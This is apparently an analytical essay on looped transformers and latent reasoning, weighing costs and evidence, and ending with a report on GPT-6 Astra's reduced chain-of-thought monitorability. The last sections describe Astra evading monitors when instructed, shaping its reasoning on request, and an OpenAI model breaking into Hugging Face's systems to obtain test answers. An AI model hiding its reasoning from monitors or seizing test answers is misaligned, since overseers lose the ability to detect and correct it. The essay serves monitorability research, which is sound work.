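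In *SMELT* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance made a stricter comparison. They looped the middle half of the layers twice, narrowed the model to offset the extra computation, and added experts to restore the lost parameters. The looped and ordinary models then had nearly equal computation per token, total parameters and cache size. At sizes up to 54 billion parameters, the looped models reached the same prediction error with 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation. This is the best evidence so far that looping itself can be worthwhile.

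The table compares these models by how many layers each token goes through. The last column counts heavy operations, assuming five per layer. The Aether post uses the same method to estimate that Qwen3-235B-A22B, an ordinary model, performs 470 per token.

| Model | Parameters | Loops | Layers per token | Heavy operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average | 132 | 660 |
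| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 4 | 192 | 960 |
| Nanbeige4.2 (2026) | 3 billion | 2 | 44 | 220 |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion | 2 | 54 | 270 |
| SMELT's largest (2026) | 54 billion, without embeddings | 2, middle half only | about 45 | about 225 |

Loop counts alone exaggerate the contrast, since Huginn repeats 4 layers per loop and Ouro repeats 48. But the three models from 2026 still apply fewer layers to each token than the two from 2025, and fewer than a large ordinary model. Loopie applies 54 layers to each token, while the ordinary model it competed with applies 48. None of the five comes close to 10,000 heavy operations per token.

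The path through a whole answer can be much longer if loops share a cache, and some developers have begun using shared caches. Koi-4B, the model in *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026), runs up to four loops. When it keeps only the last loop's keys and values, the cache for a 128,000-token request shrinks from 7.5 to 3.0 gibibytes and scores fall by 0 to 3 percent. The first loop on each new token then reads what the fourth loop stored for earlier tokens, so every token can add about three loops to the longest unreadable path. Even if we count only the three attention layers in Koi-4B's repeated block, that path would pass 10,000 heavy operations within a few hundred tokens. As with Huginn, though, the developers turned on cache sharing without retraining the model.

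Shared caches have worked less well in other models. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that its developers tried one but kept separate caches because they performed better. Marchenko and colleagues found that reusing the last loop's cache damaged long chains of reasoning in their larger model. We therefore can't assume that every looped model has this route, though a low loop count doesn't rule it out.

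### Why two loops?

The preference for two loops could have three explanations: more loops are a poor use of computation, they make training unstable, or nobody has tried hard enough. All three are partly true, but the first looks strongest.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, trained nearly 600 models with 58 million to 919 million parameters and up to 16 loops. They then fitted a formula for how many copies of the repeated block a given number of loops is worth:

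g = exp[1.11 × (1 − T^−0.24 × B^−1.02)]

T is the number of loops the model runs and B is the number that backpropagation covers. If training covers every loop, two loops are worth 1.9 copies of the block, four are worth 2.5, eight are worth 2.8 and 16 are worth 2.9. The value never exceeds 3.0. The cost of training the block, meanwhile, rises in proportion to the number of loops. Two loops are therefore almost a fair trade and 16 are a terrible one. Stretching the formula to Huginn's 32 loops, of which it trained eight, gives a block that costs as much as 16 single passes and is worth 2.9 copies. (That is outside the range Xiong and colleagues tested, and Huginn varied its loop count, so it is only a rough illustration.)

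Truncated backpropagation lets a model run more loops for the same computation by training only some of them. But at every size Xiong and colleagues tried, running four loops and training all four worked better than running eight and training two.

In Xiong and colleagues' formula, the best choice is not to loop at all, which seems to contradict *SMELT*. The results probably differ because Xiong and colleagues used dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Looping a dense model within a fixed budget means giving up parameters, whereas a mixture-of-experts model can regain them with little extra compute by adding experts. But *SMELT* also reports that two loops beat three or four, and Gao and colleagues found that the advantage of looping compared with adding new layers was greatest at two loops.

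Prediction error may understate the benefit of loops, because they help more with reasoning than with facts. *SMELT*'s gains on benchmarks were larger than its improvement in prediction error would suggest. But reasoning scores also level off as loops are added. In Marchenko and colleagues' model, the second loop added 16 points on GSM8K, the third 5 and the fourth less than 2.

Instability is a problem, but researchers are finding ways around it. In *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer block with 6, 9 and 12 loops. The 9-loop model learned more slowly than the 6-loop one, and the 12-loop model stopped learning within the first 2,000 steps. Its activations kept growing, and its gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, fluctuated sharply. Because every loop applies the same weights, a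 small amplification in one loop repeats in the next and compounds.

Fu and colleagues fixed this by feeding the previous loop's output to every layer, but only as the query in its attention step. The earlier output can then steer what the layer looks up without adding directly to the activations. With this change, models of 127 million and 318 million parameters trained smoothly at 12 loops. *Loop-μP* (2026) proposes a simpler fix, shrinking each loop's contribution in proportion to the number of loops.

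If instability were the main obstacle, a stable run with many loops should show a large benefit. Ouro's developers cut the number of loops from eight to four after the training loss began to spike. Marchenko and colleagues trained a model stably with eight loops, but found that loops five to eight each changed the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats or less, despite the extra computation. A reduction of 0.01 nats makes the correct token about 1 percent more probable.

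Some researchers dispute the two-loop limit. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a recipe for looping mixture-of-experts models more often and tests it on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. But at least some of those models were trained on only 10 billion tokens, a budget at which Loopie would still have been doing worse than the ordinary model it was compared with. Tests at that scale are too small to show whether more loops would be worthwhile in a much larger model.

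The lack of large trials limits how confident anyone should be. Of the models in the table above that use more than four loops, Huginn is the largest, and it dates from early 2025. A leading company could have tested 16 loops on a far bigger model without publishing the results. These experiments also provide little evidence about heavy reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to use its loops better. Ouro's developers reported no gain from reinforcement learning on their final model, but that was one attempt on a small model.

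In Xiong and colleagues' formula, the best loop count rises with training computation if the model's size is fixed, for instance by a device's memory. But ten times the computation justifies only about 1.7 times as many loops. At that rate, going from two loops to 17, the point at which a 120-layer block would cross 10,000 heavy operations, would take several thousand times as much computation, so a sudden move to deep loops would need a better method.

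### Adding loops after training

A developer could also release a model with two loops and raise the number later, but whether this works depends on how the model was trained. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, compared small models of 46 million to 110 million parameters. When a model trained only with two loops ran with six, its loss rose by between 0.5 and 1 nat, which cuts the probability of the correct token by roughly 40 to 60 percent. When a model trained with a mix of two, three and four loops ran with eight, its loss rose by only 0.038 nats.

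Even in that model, the extra loops neither harmed performance nor improved it. *Parcae* (2026) likewise finds that the gains from adding loops at inference shrink exponentially, so performance approaches a limit. The "dial" that worried Ryan Greenblatt therefore exists only if the developer prepared the model for it in training, and turning it well past the trained range has not yet made a model reason much better.

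Developers can also train an ordinary model to loop. Just running it twice doesn't work, because its first layers were trained to take words as input, not the output of its last layers. When Marchenko and colleagues looped Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way, the second and third passes stayed slightly worse than the first even after more training. They fixed this with a single learned number that sets how much of the original input to mix back in at each loop. They then trained the model on another 60 billion tokens, and the whole conversion took under 1 percent of the computation used to train the original model.

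*Learning from Recurrence* tests conversion at greater depths. Its looped models start from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that had completed the first stage of pretraining. The number of loops then rises gradually from one to an average of 8 or 32, over up to 50 billion tokens of training. So a developer doesn't have to commit to looping at the start of a training run. But according to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers found that training with loops from scratch worked better than converting. The gains from conversion have also been modest. Marchenko and colleagues' looped Qwen scored 71.0 percent on GSM8K, against 66.6 percent for the same model with the same extra training and no loops. The ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen, with the same extra training, scored 82.9 percent.

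## What a developer gains and loses by moving reasoning out of text

Looping has improved models only modestly so far, so a developer's decision about latent reasoning depends heavily on what the model costs to train and run, and on the disadvantages of losing a readable record. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists six reasons to expect a switch to neuralese and seven to expect developers to stay with text, and reaches no confident conclusion. But most of the arguments apply to only one kind of latent reasoning. Some are reasons to add a few loops while keeping the written chain of thought, and others matter only if the developer wants to replace the text altogether.

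### Seventeen bits per token

The best-known argument for neuralese is that writing reasoning as text discards information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. The activations behind that choice contain thousands of numbers, each often stored in 16 bits during training. In a model 16,384 numbers wide, they take up 262,144 bits, while a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens carries at most about 166,000 bits. One set of activations therefore has room for more information than the entire written chain.

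But these figures measure capacity, which a model may not need. The 17-bit limit applies only to what passes from the upper layers back to the lower ones, since the cache carries the rest forward. A few bits are sometimes enough, as in the iterated squaring example, where the next step needs only the number 97. The Aether post adds that a narrow channel might even help, since the early layers can specialise in processing words if they don't have to handle everything the model has worked out so far. Words may also be more reliable than continuous thoughts because they leave more room for correcting errors. However, the post paraphrases the researcher Eric Drexler, who thought it would be strange if symbols for "mouth noises" turned out to be the best language for machines that can use rich vectors.

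The experiments don't yet show that models need the wider channel. Coconut used the channel's full width but did worse at maths than written reasoning, and the full-bandwidth transformer's reasoning was no longer shorter after instruction tuning. Both tests used small models. An ordinary looped model with separate caches doesn't widen the channel, so the information argument supports building hidden-state feedback rather than loops.

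Two other arguments in the post are about what neuralese could do in principle. A model that can reason in both text and hidden steps can do everything a model limited to text can, and can use hidden steps whenever they are more efficient. Training might also find better ways to combine reasoning steps inside the weights than in a sequence of words, because there are more possibilities to choose from. Both points may be right even if no one can train such a model at a reasonable price. The analogies with human thought are weaker still. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but most people find it useful to write things down.

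### How many words must a loop replace?

Written reasoning is expensive because a model produces it one token at a time, a process called *decoding*. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) notes that interactive services spend most of their time and money on decoding. A model that did more computation per token and wrote fewer tokens might be cheaper and faster to run.

Whether it would be cheaper depends on how many tokens it saves. If a model has L layers and runs m of them r times, *SMELT* gives its effective depth as L + (r − 1)m. Dividing by L, and writing s for the looped share of the layers and k for the number of loops, gives the increase in computation per token:

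c = 1 + s(k − 1)

If repeating layers multiplies the computation per token by c, the model saves computation only if it writes fewer than 1/c as many tokens. Running half the layers four times gives c = 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so the number of tokens has to fall below 40 percent of what it was. Running the same half twice gives c = 1.5 and a break-even point of 67 percent. Running every layer four times, as Ouro does, gives c = 4 and a break-even point of 25 percent.

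The formula leaves out parts of the model that run only once. When Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the middle half of a 12-layer model twice in *LoopTitan*, computation rose by 31 percent instead of the 50 percent given by the formula. The difference probably comes from the output layer, which takes up a large share of the computation in such a small model. In a frontier model the increase should be closer to 50 percent.

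The formula also ignores the prompt, which is a bigger problem because the model has to loop over those tokens too. Suppose the prompt has P tokens and the ordinary model writes N. If the looped model writes a fraction f of that number, it saves computation when 2.5(P + fN) < P + N, or

f < 0.4 − 0.6 × P/N

With a prompt of 3,000 tokens and 10,000 tokens of output, the break-even point falls from 40 to 22 percent. If the prompt is two-thirds as long as the output, the looped model can't save computation however little it writes. A coding assistant that reads several files before it fixes a bug could easily have a prompt that long relative to its output. Reusing a processed prompt would help, but only when requests share the same material.

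There is little evidence that loops shorten reasoning this much. Raschka points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 percent more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance, so Sol uses about 56 percent as many. A reduction of that size would offset the extra compute of running half the layers twice, but not four times. It also came from an ordinary difference in model size, not from loops. More capable models tend to write less because they make fewer mistakes, so a developer can shorten reasoning without loops.

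A model can save compute by using fewer loops on easy tokens. This is awkward for a service that processes many users' tokens together, because the tokens would finish at different times. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) presents a scheduler that regroups the tokens between loops. It achieved up to 99 percent of the estimated maximum speedup on Ouro and 83 to 96 percent on Huginn. If half the layers loop, and tokens average two loops instead of four, the break-even point rises from 40 to 67 percent.

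Hidden-state feedback can save computation much more easily than loops can. Each continuous thought takes about as much computation as writing one token, so any reduction in the number of steps is a saving. On grade-school maths, Coconut used about a third as many steps as written reasoning, but it was less accurate. Hidden-state feedback could therefore cut running costs more than loops could, but it hasn't yet done so without losing accuracy.

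### When memory is the limit

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from memory, often limits a service more than computation does. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it does only about two arithmetic operations for each byte it reads, so most of its arithmetic units are idle. Providers reduce this waste by processing conversations in batches that share one reading of the weights. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth therefore limits the attention step at any batch size.

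When a chip runs a looped model, it normally has to load the looped block's weights again for each pass. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025) therefore estimates that when memory is the limit, L loops take L times as long as one.

The table applies this to a model that runs half its layers four times, assuming a short prompt.

| What limits the service | Cost per token compared with no loops | Written tokens must fall below |
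|---|---|---|
| Computation | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Reading the weights | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Reading the cache | 2.5 times at the same text length | 63% |
| Storing a separate cache for each loop | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Storing one cache for all loops | The same | 100% |

The target for cache reads is easier to meet because each new token in a shorter answer also has less to read. Total reading grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, so if f is the new length as a fraction of the old, the condition is 2.5f² < 1, or f < 0.63. With a long prompt, the threshold drops back towards 0.40.

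The last row matters most for the question of neuralese. If a service is short of cache space, sharing one cache across loops makes any reduction in written tokens worthwhile. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* reports that, in simulations of long conversations on hardware with little memory, sharing increased throughput by up to 23.6 percent and cut the 90th-percentile wait for a first token by up to 83.6 percent.

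But sharing the last loop's cache also lets the longest unreadable path grow with every token. Not every model tolerates sharing as well as Huginn and Koi-4B do. On one set of benchmarks, it cut the larger Ouro model's score from 59.8 to 26.6. *BeNice!* therefore trains models to work with the last loop's cache. *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) also describes training a model under the sharing rule it will follow in use. Such training could reward a model for passing results along the unreadable path, although the training is meant only to save memory.

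In an ordinary looped model, the second loop on a token has to wait for the first. A parallel loop transformer avoids this wait by giving the second loop the first loop's result from the *previous* token, which is already available, so both loops can run at once. The total computation is still higher, but the extra work runs on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. In a test with four conversations at a time, going from two loops to three increased the time per token only from 4.9 to 5.0 milliseconds.

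Like neuralese, this design carries a hidden state from one token to the next, but the state moves up one loop with each token and stops at the last loop. Later loops read the first loop's cache, which saves memory and prevents information from flowing from a later loop back to an earlier one. The unreadable path in a two-loop version is therefore no longer than in an ordinary two-loop model.

Developers who care about readable reasoning therefore have a reason to prefer it, but it may somewhat reduce quality. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Loop Your Transformer* that the original version didn't consistently keep the gains from looping. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, they restored those gains by changing how each loop combines its inputs. Among the models *BeNice!* tested, the last loop's cache was the best one to share.

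### What sharing layers saves

Looping also reduces the memory needed for weights. A model that runs half its layers four times and the rest once stores 40 percent as many layers as an ordinary model of the same depth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives reasons to think this saving is becoming more valuable. Memory capacity determines the minimum hardware needed to hold a model, and the fast memory in AI chips cost 35 percent more per gigabyte in 2025 than in 2023. On a phone, the saving could determine whether a model fits in memory.

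Large mixture-of-experts models, though, can also add depth without adding parameters by using more layers with fewer experts in each. Tian and colleagues therefore tested what reusing weights contributes by itself, and their results undercut *SMELT*, until then the best evidence that looping is worthwhile.

Tian and colleagues converted an ordinary model into *SMELT*'s looped design one change at a time, adding the reuse of weights last. The finished looped model reduced prediction error by 6.3 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The version before it, which had the same depth but separate weights for every layer, reduced the error by 7.0 thousandths, a difference within the noise. Most of the improvement came from making the model deeper and narrower, with smaller experts. Changing only the ordinary model's optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, reduced the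 error by 23.6 thousandths.

In another test, which allowed extra computation, looping through the middle layers a second time reduced the error by 11.5. A deeper ordinary model with the same number of parameters and the same computation reduced it by 10.4, so reusing the layers accounted for about a tenth of the gain.

Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, compared with 54 billion in *SMELT*, and they trained on much less text relative to model size. Reuse might help more at a larger scale. It seemed to help slightly in their 3-billion-parameter runs with the better optimizer, but the effect was within the noise. Ekbote and colleagues reached a similar result with dense models of 300 million parameters, where doubling the depth with new layers worked better than looping for about the same training computation. For now, it looks as if looping is mainly a way to store a deep model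 in less memory, and a developer with plenty of memory could get almost the same result from an ordinary one.

### What recurrence does to training

The strongest technical objection to neuralese is that passing a hidden state from token to token rules out parallel training, and parallel training is largely why transformers became dominant. Loops within a token avoid this problem.

The Aether post suggests that the objection that recurrence slows training may weaken as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training computation. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write out its attempts token by token anyway, so recurrence slows it down less than it slows pretraining. Companies used to use about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training. When xAI announced Grok 4 in 2025, it seemed to imply that it had used equal amounts for both.

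Recurrence would make training much more expensive even if the budget were split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Suppose it made pretraining ten times as expensive and didn't change the cost of reinforcement learning. The whole run would cost 5.5 times as much with an equal split, and 9.9 times as much if pretraining had originally cost 100 times as much as reinforcement learning. To keep the total below twice the original cost, reinforcement learning would have to account for about 89 percent of the original budget. Assuming that reinforcement learning costs the same also favors recurrence, because an ordinary transformer can learn from all the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel and a recurrent one can't.

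A developer could avoid most of this cost by pretraining an ordinary transformer and adding recurrence afterwards. But the model would then have to learn a new way of reasoning without examples, because its pretraining text shows people reasoning in words and no comparable collection of useful activations exists. The model also still has to produce essays, emails and code. It gains less from leaving its hidden concepts unwritten if they stay close to words, but has to translate them back if they drift far away. Looped models largely avoid these problems because they learn from the same text as other models and can still reason in it.

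Looping makes a model effectively deeper, which raises the minimum time for each training step because a signal has to pass through all the layers in turn. Developers rarely let a run last more than six months, since newer hardware and methods would overtake it. If a model were 2.5 times as deep and each step took 2.5 times as long, the run would have time for only 40 percent as many steps. Larger batches make up for some of this, but beyond a certain size they help much less. The limit matters most for the largest training runs, which are the ones frontier developers care about, and it gives them a reason to stop at two loops even if a small model benefits from four.

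### What readable reasoning is worth

Developers also benefit commercially from being able to read their models' reasoning. If a model ignores an instruction, an engineer can read its reasoning to see whether it misread the prompt or gave something else priority. Written reasoning also helps developers detect misuse and train models. The Aether post gives the example of OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains models on reasoning traces.

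A commenter on the post suggested that readable reasoning could also make models more capable. A person or another model could find the step where an attempt went wrong, insert a correction and let the model continue from there. If the new attempt succeeded, the developer could train on it. The post's author replied that neuralese models might eventually learn to reflect on their own activations, but agreed that this could be much harder.

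OpenAI already shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, so they have less to lose if that reasoning moves out of text. Most of the value of readable reasoning comes from what the developer does with the full text, and it is unclear how large the gain from latent reasoning would have to be to outweigh losing that.

According to the post, companies probably wouldn't keep reasoning readable for long if neuralese models turned out to be much more capable. A small advantage would be easier to pass up, especially for companies that have made safety commitments about readable reasoning.

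### A few loops or full neuralese

A developer that uses a few loops can keep its text data, parallel pretraining and written chain of thought. It also gets a deep model that takes up less memory, and perhaps slightly better reasoning. These benefits make two loops a sensible engineering choice, but ordinary layers do nearly as well, so a company that adopts loops puts little pressure on its competitors to follow.

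The incentives for full neuralese are potentially much larger, since it could pass more information between steps and replace many written tokens with a few hidden ones. But it would sacrifice most of what makes current models cheap to train and easy to debug, and the evidence doesn't support that trade today. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the possibility that reinforcement learning has now grown enough for recurrent models to be worthwhile, but that would explain a move to recurrence across tokens better than a move to loops.

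Developers may be more likely to arrive at long hidden reasoning by trying to save memory. A developer that already uses two loops, and runs short of memory for long conversations, can save a lot of it by sharing the last loop's cache. Its model would still write a chain of thought, and its engineers might regard the change as routine optimisation. But the change would remove the limit on how long the model can compute without writing anything readable.

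## GPT-6 Astra and the first reported use of recurrent depth in a frontier model

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model's performance but meant it would reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, soon replied that the reporting was confused and that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Later tests leave little doubt that Astra can do far more without writing out its reasoning than OpenAI's earlier models could, but how much of the improvement comes from looping is less clear.

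### Who said what about the architecture

The Information relied on unnamed sources. According to a Chinese summary of its article, 智东西's *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* (2026), they said the technique raises performance and lowers costs but makes it harder to see whether a model is misbehaving. The summary adds that the technique had caused concern inside OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* says the article compared OpenAI's approach to Huginn, the looped model from Geiping and colleagues, and reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

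The main claims about Astra's design have very different backing:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth, much as Huginn does | Unnamed people, through The Information |
| The technique improves performance and lowers cost | Unnamed people, through The Information |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, publicly |
| OpenAI limited looping to keep the reasoning readable | OpenAI researchers, according to Fortune |
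| Astra runs three or four loops | A guess by the author of *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* |
| Looping makes a model perform like one about 1.4 times its size | An outside developer, extrapolating from a published paper |

Astra very probably loops, since OpenAI's researchers would be unlikely to describe limiting a technique that the model doesn't use. But OpenAI has published much less about the design than about its effects. The account of training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but does not mention loops. On 5 December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

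Some safety researchers reacted sharply. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to have touched one of the AI industry's few red lines. In Axios's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit Nightingale, called the loss of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face", referring to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a test. OpenAI told Axios that Astra was not thinking in a hidden layer. It acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said this was unintentional.

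Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the argument, including Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, in which they asked developers to report changes of this kind.

### How many loops fit within a factor of two?

The guess of three or four loops assumes that one pass through Astra's layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. Two loops fit Pachocki's statement just as well, because Astra could reach twice GPT-4's depth by running an equally deep stack twice. The larger looped models published in 2026 use two loops.

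Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and not with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI uses as the baseline in most of its tests. If Sol is half as deep as GPT-4, Astra could be nearly four times as deep as Sol without contradicting him.

### A dial, or just more layers

Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the figure but still wanted to know whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and get a correspondingly better model. He also asked whether Astra was an unusually large jump in what a model can do without text, and whether the design would make it natural to multiply the depth in a later training run. He wrote that the development would be a lot less concerning if Astra had only a few loops and adding more would not help much.

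Sebastian Raschka thought the matter was overblown and called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". Running the same layers again adds computation before the next token, as extra layers would, and does not by itself suppress the chain of thought. More passes might reduce the number of written steps a model needs, but so might making the model larger. Raschka suspected that The Information had either misunderstood looping or was describing another technique when it wrote that the method obscures some or all of the reasoning.

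Raschka is right about two models of equal depth, but Greenblatt is more worried about how easily a developer could make a model deeper. Making an ordinary model deeper makes pretraining slower and more expensive, and the developer can't add depth when running it. With a looped model, a developer can train with a few loops and hope the model works with more. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the same concern and says that if anyone builds a model that performs 10,000 hidden operations in sequence, it will probably be a looped one.

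If OpenAI followed Huginn closely, the number of passes Astra makes can be adjusted at inference. Raschka also describes a more elaborate design called mixture-of-recursions, in which a trained router gives hard tokens more passes than easy ones. Pachocki's statement is compatible with either design.

But running more loops may not help much. In published experiments, loops beyond the trained range added almost nothing. Raschka reports that Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model, barely gained from more than two passes, while training became much slower and more expensive. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than Astra, so it makes a benefit from extra loops less likely but doesn't rule it out.

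### How much Astra can do without text

Within days, test results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release, answered Greenblatt's question about a jump in unwritten reasoning. UK AISI gave Astra competition mathematics problems to answer without a chain of thought and estimated its no-text time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that contamination (test problems appearing in the training data) may have inflated Astra's figure.

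*Think Fast*, a 2026 paper with a broader set of tests, had estimated a horizon of 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5 and a doubling time of 373 days. At that rate, the increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would have taken a little over three years. *Think Fast* had forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade.

Researchers then ran Astra on the *Think Fast* tests and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. To estimate a horizon, they plot success rates against the time each task takes a human, fit an S-shaped curve, and find where it crosses 50 percent. This works badly for Astra, which scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 tests. There were too few long tasks that it failed, so the curve was nearly flat and small changes moved the crossing point a long way. The answer depends heavily on how the researchers deal with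 this:

| Method | Astra's no-text time horizon |
|---|---|
| UK AISI's competition mathematics problems | 30.9 minutes |
| All 31 short-answer tests | 2.5 hours |
| The same tests plus 10 imaginary longer ones, all scored zero | 19 minutes |
| Short-answer tests, leaving out those Astra has nearly mastered | 9 minutes |
| Median of the 16 tests that give a usable horizon individually | 2 to 3 minutes |

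The researchers think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be from 8 minutes to an hour. Their preferred method adds hypothetical tests and assumes Astra would score zero on them. One reader objected that this assumption contradicts the curve fitted to the real data. The researchers replied that they could infer little from the curve because Astra has mastered so many of the tasks. They added that Astra still does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would probably fail much longer ones. Their reply seems right, but the number of hypothetical tests is arbitrary, and varying their number and length moves the central estimate between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

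The last row of the table understates the change because it leaves out every test that became too easy for Astra. Taken at face value, it would mean no improvement over GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes. That baseline is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from under a minute to 62 minutes. A tenfold increase is a reasonable central guess, but a threefold increase is also consistent with the data.

The raw scores are better evidence that something changed. Without a chain of thought, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. Some of the differences are enormous:

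| Test, without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles of the same kind) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Having seen the mathematics problems before would not explain Astra's gains on visual puzzles and look-up chains. The look-up test fits the looping explanation particularly well because each step needs the result of the previous one, and Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten links. Sudoku fits less well because it also seems to need many dependent steps, but Astra's score barely changed.

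The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI offers no setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, so the researchers used low reasoning effort and told the model to answer immediately, an instruction they had not given the earlier models. They confirmed that Astra produced no hidden reasoning tokens. They did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the gain over GPT-5.5 may predate Astra.

Astra did better still when it had meaningless filler text to process before answering. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics problem raised its score by about 12 points. Filler lets a model do more work in parallel, but it adds much depth only if the model's loops share a cache. The result doesn't show whether Astra's loops share one, but it means that a horizon measured on questions without filler may understate what Astra can do in a long context.

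### Harder to monitor

OpenAI tested monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done. OpenAI gave the monitor either Astra's chain of thought, its actions and final answers, or both, and compared the monitor's answers with the known facts.

A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote shorter chains, some empty or nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed, though it persisted in a few kinds of test. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra, while those that saw only actions did better.

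Astra is also much better at controlling what its chain of thought looks like. OpenAI measures this by asking a model to reason under an arbitrary rule, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In UK AISI's version of the test, Astra scored 93 percent and Sol 48 percent. If a model can shape its reasoning on request, its developer has less reason to trust that reasoning as a record. UK AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was compressed but generally understandable, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

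When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it succeeded more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. In one experiment with mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, a monitor that saw everything always noticed when Astra was working on them. This is probably the best evidence that Astra falls well short of neuralese, since a model with long hidden chains of reasoning should be able to do at least some of that work without writing it down.

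OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better aligned than Sol. Across 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. The lower count is encouraging, but some of the drop could reflect missed cases if Astra is harder to monitor. In most of the tests where Astra avoided detection, it had been instructed to do so, and UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

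### Did the loops cause it?

Extra depth could explain the whole increase in UK AISI's measurement, in which Astra's horizon is 8.6 times Sol's. *Think Fast* tentatively estimates from open models that the horizon doubles with 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, Astra would need to be about 2.3 times as deep as Sol, which is compatible with Pachocki's statement if Sol was somewhat shallower than GPT-4. However, the paper's estimate is rough and may not apply to depth added by loops.

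Depth seems to be a weaker explanation for the trouble with monitoring. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. If the estimate is right, Astra's loops would have had a modest effect on that ability.

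OpenAI has mostly pointed to other causes. In his first reply, Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". His essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, gives three reasons. The first is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. The second is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. The third is that better pretraining makes models much smarter before they write anything.

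OpenAI writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought. Instead, this control grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI's statement does not cover Astra's ability to work without text. OpenAI found that the two abilities are correlated, but ruling out architecture as a cause of one does not show what caused the other.

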